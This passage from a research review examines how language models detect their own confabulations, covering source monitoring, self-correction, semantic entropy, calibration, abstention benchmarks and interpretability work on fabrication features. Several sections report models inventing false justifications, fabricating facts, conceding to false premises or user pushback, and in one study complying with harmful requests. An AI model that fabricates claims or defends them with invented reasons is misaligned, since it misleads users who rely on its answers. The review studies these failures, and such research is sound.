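An external checker can discard a model's false candidates in code and mathematics, but most questions people ask have no such checker. For those questions, the model has to rely on whatever it can detect about its own output. Theories of confabulation suggest that it might help to have a record of where a claim came from, a second look at a claim that has already come to mind, or a quick feeling that the claim is right. Researchers have found traces of all three in language models, but models often fail to use them, and the most popular measure of confidence responds to variety as well as to error.

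### Telling the model's words from the user's

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six open models a task that psychologists use to test reality monitoring in people. In half the trials, the model received two related words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to supply the second. The model then had to say whether it had been given the second word or had supplied it, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

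When this question came within the same trial, every model identified all of its own words correctly, but the incomplete pair was still in the input for the model to check. Accuracy for supplied words varied more, and fell to 47.9% for one of the smallest models in one version of the task. Copying errors were the best predictor of failure. When a model wrote a different word from the one supplied, it was much more likely to get the source wrong.

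In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. In some runs they also received feedback after each answer. Their average accuracy was:

| | Supplied words | Self-generated words |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% |
| All runs | 66.4% | 47.6% |

Guessing would give 50%. Without feedback, the models attributed 76% of the supplied words to an outside source, but also 62% of their own. Much of their apparent skill with supplied words was therefore a habit of answering "external". One version of Google's Gemma 3 disowned every one of its own words in 376 of 400 runs. To separate skill from habit, Ranjan and colleagues computed

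d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of its own words that a model identifies as its own, F is the share of supplied words that it wrongly claims, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that cannot tell the two apart scores 0. Without feedback, most of the models scored about 0. The exception was Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, which scored 2.01 after 10 pairs. An unbiased model would get that score by being right about 84% of the time on both kinds of word.

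Feedback reduced the bias but did not make the models more accurate overall. Averaged over both kinds of word, accuracy was 57.4% without feedback and 56.6% with it. The effect varied widely between models. The smaller standard Gemma model scored −0.95, so it had some information about the source but began to give the opposite answer. Llama 3.3 improved to 2.28, but its confidence became misleading. With feedback, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 34% of the time, when it should be more than 50%.

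Across all the delayed tests, confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy. Within a run, average confidence was 0.001 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones on the six-point scale. Confidence depended mostly on which model was answering. It also rose slightly when the two words were closely related, whether or not the answer was right.

These may not be memory failures in the human sense, since a model's input normally includes the whole conversation. But Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum input length at their software's default. If the longer conversations exceeded it, the early pairs would have been cut and the models could only have guessed. Llama 3.3's good scores make such truncation less likely, unless its default was higher.

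The task also doesn't test whether a model can tell a claim it learned in training from one it has just made up, which is the distinction that matters most for fabrication. If a model gives the student one real article and one invented article, both count as self-generated. A perfect score would show only that the model can tell its own words from the user's, which would stop it from attributing its own mistakes to the user. To test the missing distinction, researchers would have to ask the model which of its claims it had met in training and check the answers against a searchable copy of the training text.

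### Words placed in a model's mouth

A person who judges whether a memory is real may draw on traces of the mental work that produced it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models use anything similar:

1. The model reads a sentence and has to give the word that comes to mind.
2. The experimenter replaces its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
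3. The experimenter asks whether the model meant to say that word or whether it was an accident.

The models usually answered that it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a direction representing "bread" to the model's activations before the reply. The model accepted the word as its own more often, and made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the direction afterwards, while the model read the question about its intention, had no similar effect. The answer therefore depended partly on the model's internal state before the reply, not just on whether "bread" looked odd in the text. The experiment covered 50 pairs of sentences and words, and the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested.

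This kind of source monitoring checks whether the model was about to produce a word, not whether the word is true. When a model invents a citation in the ordinary way, its earlier activations lead to that citation, so the citation would pass this check. Altering the activations also caused a new fabrication, the false explanation for "bread".

In another test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the two best models noticed and named an injected concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. None of the standard models reported an injection in 100 runs with no injection. The paper calls the ability "highly unreliable". The two tests worked best at different layers, which suggests that models use several mechanisms rather than one general monitor.

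### Errors that models recognise when asked separately

In theories of strategic retrieval, a person verifies a memory after it comes back. Models can often do this on request, even for false claims that they have just defended. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave an early demonstration with ChatGPT and GPT-4. They asked 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and airline routes. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before doing any work, and then wrote a justification. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.)

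When the researchers asked about such claims in a new conversation, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models could reject these claims but had produced them anyway, to fit an answer they had already given. But every claim the researchers checked this way was false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would also have scored well.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested whether models retract such errors without prompting. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City might answer "Hillary Clinton", but give a different city when asked separately where Clinton was born. Yang and Jia collected wrong answers that a model contradicted in this way and let the model continue writing after each one. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters retracted between 1.5% and 26% of these answers, depending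 on the model and the type of question. They rarely retracted correct answers, so most of their retractions were justified.

Yang and Jia then trained a probe on other questions to separate right answers from wrong ones, and applied it to the activations at the end of each answer. The probe was poor at detecting which of these answers were wrong, but it predicted well which ones the model would retract. Uncertainty was a much weaker predictor. They call what the probe measures the model's momentary belief. Steering the activations towards "wrong" made the models retract over 70% of a mixed set of right and wrong answers, and steering towards "right" reduced retractions to nearly zero.

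This resembles Schnider's reality filter in that an early signal affects whether the speaker stands by a statement, whatever else the speaker knows. But the signal in the models can be wrong in both directions, leading a model to retract a true statement or stand by a false one. Strengthening the signal produces more retractions without making them better. Training on examples of correct retraction did help, mainly by making the signal more accurate.

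A model's treatment of an error also depends on who seems to have made it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The size of the "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

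Tsui measures a model's blind spot by comparing how often it recovers from errors in user messages with how often it recovers from the same errors in its own replies. A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in user messages but only 28% of those in its own replies has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average across 14 models was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training, where the usual collections of worked answers contain almost no examples of someone correcting a mistake. Further training on 5,306 such examples reduced the blind spot by 76%.

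Every item in Tsui's benchmark contains an error, so these reductions do not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. The errors were also planted. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

That range is far below the 67% and 87% Zhang and colleagues found, probably because the studies used different kinds of errors. Their snowballing experiment used simple claims that a model had improvised to defend an answer, and Yang and Jia included only errors that the model contradicted elsewhere. Both selections therefore favour errors that the model can recognise. Models often have unused knowledge that would expose an error, but Tsui's figures suggest that they lack it for many of their natural errors.

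Models also do not always object to errors that come from the user. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compares requests to verify a false claim with requests for information that contain the same claim. In its tests, models objected less when the user only wanted information, and they often mixed their objections with agreement. They also objected less when the user attributed the claim to a textbook than to a friend. A model may therefore have a working check for false claims that a request for information does not activate.

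### Measuring confidence by agreement

If a model has no firm basis for an answer, it may give a different one each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a test that requires no labelled examples of errors. They ask the model the same question several times and group together answers that mean the same thing, which they define as each answer implying the other. In its simplest form, semantic entropy is

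SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If all the answers mean the same thing, the result is 0. If ten answers all mean different things, it is ln 10, or about 2.30. Three questions show how it works. They come from the paper, but the counts are invented:

| Question | Ten answers | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | "Paris" (4), "It's Paris" (3), "France's capital is Paris" (3) | 1.09 | 0 |
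| What does the drug sotorasib target? | KRAS G12C (6), KRAS G12D (4) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| What does the stard10 protein do? | Ten different functions | 2.30 | 2.30 |

A measure based on wording would rate the model as less certain about Paris than about the drug. Grouping answers by meaning corrects this. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. Entropy based on wording scored 0.691, and asking the model to judge whether its own answer was true scored 0.698, although this last method seemed to improve with larger models.

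The method can flag a correct answer as a likely error. A model correctly answered that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service on 1 October 1998, but some of its other answers gave only the year. The program counted these as two different meanings because the year alone does not imply the full date.

Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model repeats consistently, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. The confident false answers in *The Alignment Paradox*, most of which returned with the same invented name, would have low semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to catch arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. This is another sense of the word, which Kim and colleagues use for errors that persist after rewording.

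In long answers, one fabrication can make later ones harder to detect. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers against the web. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, a claim was more likely to lack support if the previous one did. The relative risk rose from 1.08 in a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 1.71 in an 8-billion-parameter one. Unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim were nearly four times as common as those that came first in a series, and their semantic entropy was 28–34% lower. For instance, after inventing a university for someone, a model may name a matching degree with little uncertainty.

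In Chakrabarti's results, the 8-billion-parameter model was less likely than the smallest model to make an unsupported claim, whether the preceding claim was supported or not. After a supported claim, the chance of an unsupported one was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. After an unsupported claim, the chance was about 80% in the smallest model and about 50% in the larger one, calculated by multiplying the first two figures by the relative risks. Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is therefore true only in relative terms, because an unsupported claim raised the chance of another by a greater proportion in the larger model.

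To explain the lost signal, Chakrabarti compares each model with a stronger one. For every possible next token x,

δ(x) = ln p_model(x) − ln p_stronger(x)

measures how far the two disagree. After a fabrication begins, the model's own uncertainty drops by half within a single token, while the disagreement with the stronger model takes three to five tokens to drop by half. Adjusting the probabilities to even out this disagreement removed 35–74% of the later unsupported claims. The length of the answers changed by no more than 0.5%, and a measure of variety in wording changed by about 1% on average. This is further evidence that fabrication can fall without a loss of variety, although variety in wording is a long way from useful novelty. The adjustment also needs a second model, so it is an external check.

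### Calibration before and after post-training

Semantic entropy ranks answers by how doubtful they are. Calibration is stricter, because the confidence figure itself must be accurate. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured calibration with a similar method. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right. They ran over 650 such tests on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and mathematics questions.

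Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation, similar to that of Kalai and colleagues, is that ordinary training tends to remove any mismatch between confidence and accuracy because correcting it would improve the model's predictions. But this works only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. To test this, they trained a small add-on to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. The models for which this prediction was easiest were also the best calibrated.

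Post-training often damaged calibration, usually by making models overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained on worked answers were fairly well calibrated, while a version further trained on human preferences was not. A filter that withholds low-confidence answers can still work with a badly calibrated model, because it only needs confidence to be higher for answers that are more likely to be right. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 95%, and 50% of the time when its confidence is 80%, is badly calibrated, but withholding its less confident answers would still make the remaining ones more accurate on average.

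Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration in mathematics. A model usually cannot predict its answer before working through the problem, so the explanation for calibration no longer applies. Base models that reasoned step by step became underconfident, which matters for whether a filter would remove good ideas.

### How often models abstain

A check is useful only if the model acts on it, for example by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A model's score is the percentage it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly, so declining doesn't change the score, and a model with more wrong answers than right ones scores below zero. In November 2025 only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

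Scores rose sharply within a year. On the October 2026 version, which dropped questions that had become too easy, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46, although it gave more right answers than any other model. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" helps to explain the difference. It is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully right, including partial answers and refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%. Together with the net scores, the published figures imply roughly the following results:

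| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Claude Fable 5.1 therefore gave a wrong answer to about 69% of the questions it didn't get right. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher, by 68 to 59. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule for a confidence threshold of 75%, each wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right answer earns, and Gemini 4 Carbon would score higher, by about 45 to 2.

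Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in the October version, at 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that this model tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of ability. A model can therefore rarely give wrong answers and still be highly capable. But the report attributes part of the model's gain on the index to its lower hallucination rate, so the index is not independent evidence that the model kept its other abilities. The index was also not designed to measure invention.

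A low rate can also reflect ignorance combined with caution. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. To get that rate, a model has to decline or only partly answer nearly every question it cannot get right. A model that abstains may still be able to produce the answers it withholds, just as Chen and colleagues' model could still guess when told to.

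### Does low confidence mark falsehood or unfamiliarity?

Measures based on agreement do not distinguish error from legitimate variety. If the novelist asks ten times for an invented article and gets ten different titles, semantic entropy is at its maximum of 2.30, although the model has asserted nothing false. Ten different answers to "Name a US state" give the same score when all ten are right. Lee's formula for creativity was also an entropy, computed over tokens instead of meanings, so it measured creativity with roughly the same quantity that others use to detect fabrication. A filter that blocked high entropy everywhere would necessarily reduce variety.

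A filter could avoid this problem by applying the measure only to questions with a single right answer, but it would still remove some correct answers. On school mathematics problems, Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reasoned step by step, their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality. Suppose 18 of 50 samples give the right answer and the other 32 are split among 16 wrong ones. The model's confidence is 36%, so a filter that requires 50% would withhold the right answer.

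The loss would be greater for new ideas. If only one candidate in 1,000 solves an open problem, as in the earlier example of a generator with a perfect checker, the right answer will never have a majority. Agreement measures how often a model produces an answer, and it may produce a discovery only rarely.

Better calibration would not solve this. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 30% confidence in each of 100 conjectures. About 30 of them are true, but a filter that removes anything below 75% confidence would discard all 100. Because the true and false conjectures have the same confidence, confidence can't be used to separate them. If the model instead presented them all as conjectures and stated its 30% confidence, it would keep the true ones without asserting the false ones.

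Checking each candidate separately can do better when the model can work out the answer. GPT-4 could reject 13 × 745 = 9677 by doing the arithmetic, which tests whether the claim is true regardless of how familiar it is. A model can't work out facts that follow no rule, such as a person's birthplace, so it can't distinguish a true one missing from its training text from an invented one. Interpretability researchers have found internal signals for whether a name is familiar, which could help a model abstain but would not separate these two cases.

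These experiments do not measure how much useful novelty a confidence filter would remove, because their questions have known answers. A direct test could take theorems and scientific findings published after a model's training ended and pair each with a false version that is equally new and plausible. If the model's confidence were reliably higher for the true versions, a filter could remove falsehoods and keep many new ideas. If confidence were equally low for both, the filter would be responding to unfamiliarity rather than falsehood.

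## Interpretability studies: whether the two share internal machinery

A model that says "I don't know" may have formed a made-up answer and suppressed it, or it may never have formed one. The reply looks the same in both cases, so researchers have traced the model's internal computations. They have found features that affect whether a model fabricates and weights that affect how original its ideas are. However, they have usually measured only the outcome they set out to change, either fabrication or originality.

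### Why Claude 3.5 Haiku says it can't answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built a substitute for part of the model from 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas or a request for a capital city. For each prompt they studied, they diagrammed which features strengthen or weaken which others, then tested the diagram by changing those features in the real model. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

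They used this method to compare two questions. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answers "Basketball". Asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it does not recognise, it apologises and says that it can find no record of him. The diagrams suggest the following process:

1. Any question in the assistant format activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. Declining is therefore the default.
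2. An unfamiliar name activates other features that strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. At the same time, features related to sport push the model to name a sport.
4. A familiar name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group, so the model answers. Batkin's name does not activate them, and the push towards an apology prevails.

This default comes from post-training. When the researchers removed the assistant format and gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball".

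Activating the known-answer features during the Batkin question made Haiku name an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. When the same features were inhibited during the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies that suggested uncertainty, such as "Underspecified".

The process can also go wrong without interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Karpathy's name activated several known-entity and known-answer features, though more weakly than Jordan's did, and these inhibited the "can't answer" group. The gate responded to Haiku's recognition of Karpathy, even though Haiku had no knowledge of a paper by him. When the researchers strongly inhibited the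 known-answer features, Haiku declined the Karpathy question too.

If fabrication and useful novelty share a generator whose output passes through a separate check, unsupported candidates should still form when a model holds back a fabrication. In the Batkin example, the sport features do stay active while Haiku apologises, but they represent sport in general, so the model may not have settled on a particular false answer. Activating the known-answer features might create such an answer rather than release one that had already formed. The experiment also doesn't show whether the process that produces "chess" also produces the ideas a model gives a novelist.

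Lindsey and colleagues' method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successes. In one test, activating the unfamiliar-name features should have made Haiku decline the Jordan question, but it did not. Many of the other effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

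### Features for known and unknown names in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break activations down into features, and scored each feature by

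s = f_unknown − f_known

where f_unknown and f_known are the shares of unknown and known names on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 0.75. To find a general feature, they looked for the one with the best score on whichever type of name it handled worst. It responds to the invented film "20 Angry Men" but not to the real "12 Angry Men". Reversing the subtraction gave them a feature for known names.

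They then asked the post-trained 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown names of each type. Adding the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question, and deleting that feature's direction from its weights made it decline far less often than normal. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one case the model invented a birth date for Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player. They saw similar but weaker effects in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

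Adding the unknown-name feature also made the model decline to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born, so it did not improve the model's judgement. This kind of steering reduces fabrication mainly by making the model stop answering.

The feature responds to unfamiliarity, not to whether something exists. Ferrando and colleagues collected the titles of 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often on these titles, and the known-name features less often. A gate of this kind would therefore block both true and invented answers about a new song.

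A gate based on names might still let through many new ideas, because a conjecture about prime numbers can consist entirely of familiar terms. For the same reason, it would miss a false claim that combines familiar names, as Haiku's answer about Karpathy did. It would therefore block less useful novelty than a filter on unfamiliar claims, but it would also catch fewer fabrications.

The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. When Gemma answers a question about a song, components in its later layers copy facts from the activations at the title to the answer. Adding the feature weakens this step, even for names the model knows. The check is therefore not fully separate from the generator, since it changes what the model can retrieve as well as whether it answers. Theories of strategic retrieval describe a similar overlap, in which the prefrontal cortex both directs a memory search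 and verifies the result.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features with autoencoders trained on the base model, yet the features control refusals in the post-trained model. They infer that post-training used a signal the base model already had. They also found another feature whose activation just before the answer begins helps predict errors. The activation was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one about 73% of the time. In ordinary text, this feature responds to phrases about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

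### How far the gate resembles a clinical failure

Haiku's mistake about Karpathy looks like a confabulation. A familiar cue brings up related material, and the model outputs it without any sign of doubt. Deleting the unknown-name direction from Gemma resembles a brain injury, because the model loses a signal and then answers questions it would otherwise have declined.

But confabulating patients often keep the ability that this gate provides. Schnider's laboratory put questions about things that do not exist, such as "Princess Lolita", to patients who acted on false beliefs. Most of their answers were "I don't know", the same response that the "can't answer" features produce when a model is asked about Michael Batkin. However, these patients cannot reject a real memory that does not apply to the present situation, such as a doctor's memory of having patients to see.

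The clinical theories place that check after a memory has become active. Haiku's gate responds to the name in the question, before there is any answer to check, so it cannot distinguish a paper Karpathy wrote from one he did not. Yang and Jia found a signal at the end of a model's answer that predicts whether the model will retract it. That signal is closer to what the patients have lost.

People and Haiku also have opposite defaults. In Schnider's theory, a memory counts as relevant to the present unless a signal marks it as irrelevant, so losing the signal causes confabulation. Haiku declines to answer unless recognition inhibits its "can't answer" features, so losing the recognition signal causes unnecessary refusals. It fabricates when recognition is too strong for what it knows. Reducing fabrication would therefore require making recognition more exact, rather than restoring a missing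 signal as a doctor would try to do.

### H-Neurons

Lindsey and Ferrando's groups looked for features with a recognisable meaning. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, instead searched for any individual neurons whose activity predicts false answers. They studied six models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters, and selected the neurons as follows:

1. They asked each model trivia questions ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without ever declining.
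2. They marked the tokens that state the answer, such as a name, and separated them from filler such as "The answer is".
3. For each neuron j at each token, they calculated its contribution as ‖h_j‖ / ‖h‖, where h is the layer's output, h_j is the part of it that comes from the neuron, and the bars denote length.
4. They trained a classifier to distinguish the answer tokens of false responses from everything else. A penalty on the weights forced most of them to zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight are the H-Neurons.

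Between 1 and 35 neurons in every 100,000 remained, depending on the model. On new trivia questions, classifiers based on them identified false answers with 70–84% accuracy, compared with 56–68% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The classifiers also worked on biomedical questions and, except in Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine. In that model, accuracy on questions about nonexistent things was 43.1%, compared with 50.6% for random neurons.

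Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 (switching them off) to 3. They measured how often the models went along with a false premise, such as that cats have feathers; went along with a misleading passage, such as one about Marie Curie; gave up a right answer when a user objected; and obeyed harmful requests. All four kinds of compliance generally rose with the factor. The average rise per unit increase in the factor was about 3 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones, although some models' rates dipped along the way. They conclude that H-Neurons represent a general tendency to comply with the user, and that fabricating an answer is one form of it.

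Whether this kind of compliance is a fault depends on the request. A novelist who asks for a story about cats with feathers needs the model to accept the premise. The prompt in the Marie Curie test asked for an answer based on the passage, so a summarisation researcher would count such an answer as correct. Switching off the H-Neurons might therefore make a model worse at fiction as well as less likely to fabricate, which would favour the one-mechanism hypothesis. Gao and colleagues did not test creative writing, but they warn that simply suppressing these neurons is not enough to reduce hallucination while keeping a model helpful.

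Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers from the post-trained models to the corresponding base models to find out when the neurons acquire their role. The classifiers still distinguished false answers from true ones better than chance. Post-training also changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of most neurons. In Mistral Small, the H-Neurons' weights changed less on average than those of about 97% of all neurons. These results fit Kalai and colleagues' argument that errors originate in ordinary next-token training.

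### Re-examining the H-Neurons

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, and confirmed that a handful of neurons can predict false answers. In Gemma, a randomly chosen false answer scored higher than a randomly chosen true one 81% of the time on trivia, 97% on biomedical questions and 63% on questions from web searches. A classifier trained on one of these sets also did better than chance on the other two.

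They did not find that these particular neurons are special. Of the 22 neurons the method selected in Gemma across the three sets of questions, 19 were strongly correlated with at least one it did not select. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty in the classifier keeps one of them more or less arbitrarily, so repeating the selection on resampled data gave noticeably different lists. The average overlap between two lists (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either list) was between 0.45 and 0.69. No neuron appeared in the lists for all three sets, although one in layer 16 appeared for both trivia and biomedical questions, and again in the medical model.

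Cavus and colleagues also report that the neurons influence the models' answers as a group. Switching off nine of them lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, a small but statistically significant drop. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The researchers take this as support for causal control.

Switching these neurons off made the model less accurate, however, which is odd if they cause false answers. One possible reason is that the scoring counted refusals as wrong, so the model may have declined more often without fabricating more. Another is that Cavus and colleagues kept neurons with any nonzero weight, which could include some whose activity predicts right answers, whereas Gao and colleagues scaled only those with positive weights. Cavus and colleagues also did not check whether switching the neurons off damages general ability, which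 they call the most important next step. Their result therefore shows that these neurons affect the answers, but not that they control fabrication.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found even less influence on accuracy. In three models, switching off H-Neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Across six subjects and five models, classifiers trained to detect hallucinations in one subject ranked a wrong answer above a right one 78% of the time in that subject, but only 56% of the time in another. Guessing would give 50%. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no single mechanism.

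That conclusion depends on a broad definition of hallucination. Their tasks included judging whether financial news is positive and whether code has a security flaw, and any wrong label counted as a hallucination. Mislabelling a news item has little in common with inventing a citation. Cavus and colleagues, who used only factual questions, found better transfer between subjects. The two studies suggest that fabricated facts share some internal signs across subjects, but that those signs do not extend to every kind of error.

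### A direction for hallucination

Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) represent a general tendency as one direction in a model's activations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to obtain such a vector from a description of a trait, such as flattery or hallucination. Researchers collect activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that do not, and calculate

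v = average with the trait − average without it

Steering with v strengthens the trait, and steering against it weakens the trait. The vector can also help predict the trait before the model replies, because the further the activations at the last token of a prompt lie in the direction of v, the more strongly the reply is likely to show the trait.

The subtraction that produces the vector is also likely to cause side effects. If the hallucinated responses are more detailed than the others, or accept the user's premises more readily, the vector will include those differences. Steering against hallucination could then make a model terse, or unwilling to go along with a story. To check, researchers would have to test the model's fiction or original ideas at the same steering strength that reduces fabrication.

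### Do models represent fiction differently from falsehood?

A model could treat the novelist and the student differently if it represented fiction and falsehood differently, but most probing studies leave out fiction. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that simple true and false statements occupy separate regions of a model's activations, and that larger models represent truth in a way that applies across more subjects. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) tested probes for support rather than truth. In Gemma 2 9B, they distinguished supported from unsupported passages in news summaries with an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines the share of unsupported passages a probe finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) On a set of artificial contradictions, probes on the same model's best layers reached only 0.70.

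Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, included statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some came from well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom, a cartoon city, is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used names that the researchers had generated, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". In 21 models, they trained a probe to separate true statements from all the rest. They then relabelled either the fictional or the generated statements as true, retrained the probe, and calculated

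retraction rate = true statements the new probe rejects / true statements the old probe accepted

where the numerator counts only statements that the old probe had accepted. If the old probe accepted 200 true statements and the new one rejects 50 of them, the rate is 25%. They also ran a version without probes, in which they put 100 fictional or generated statements in the prompt and asked the model whether a real fact was true.

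Treating the generated statements as true generally disrupted the models more than treating famous fiction as true. In the version with prompts, the retraction rate often exceeded 50%. The two kinds of statement should have had similar effects if models represented everything that is neither true nor false in the same way, so familiarity seems to matter too. Bikini Bottom probably appears many times in the models' training data, whereas the article that a novelist asks for is as new to them as Norminsk. Evidence about famous fiction may therefore not apply to fiction that a model has just invented.

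*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses a simpler measure. It asks a model whether something is real, supplies the start of the answer ("It is"), and calculates

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

from the probabilities of the next word. Each fictional thing has a real counterpart of the same type, such as a river for a river, so a difference in p cannot come from the subject alone. After further training with either of two methods, the models still separated well-known fiction from reality about as well as the original model did. Their average p for real things stayed at about 0.95. Models can therefore keep track of which famous names are fictional even when training changes other things they accept. But the measure reads the model's answer, not its internal activity, and recognising a famous fictional name may need no more than memory.

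The surrounding conversation also affects what a probe finds. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that representations of factual claims shifted strongly after the model role-played. They hardly changed after it wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a conscious language model that shared its name caused a somewhat larger shift, but far less than the role-play did. Models may therefore separate facts from an openly fictional story better than from a role they are playing, although the comparison includes only two stories.

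A more direct test would put the same invented article title in both the novelist's conversation and the student's. If a probe gave different readings for the two, the model would be representing permission to invent. Comparing the invented title with a real but obscure one in the student's conversation would then show whether the model also represents support.

### Changing the weights to make a model more original

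Lindsey and colleagues also studied a small case of invention in Haiku. Asked to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Suppressing those features, or adding a feature for "green", changed how the line was likely to end. The researchers found planned words like these in about half of the poems they examined. This is one of the clearest examples of a generator holding several candidates before the model uses one. The study did not examine whether candidates for a false citation form in the same way.

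Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, tried to make models more inventive in general. Their method changes a model's weights directly, without further training:

1. The model reads pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise".
2. For each weight, the method multiplies the weight's size by the strength of the activity that reaches it, and adds up the results over all the tokens. This gives one importance score for the creative prompts and one for the others.
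3. The method takes the weights with the highest scores for the creative prompts, say the top 10%, and drops any that are also in the top 10% for the others.
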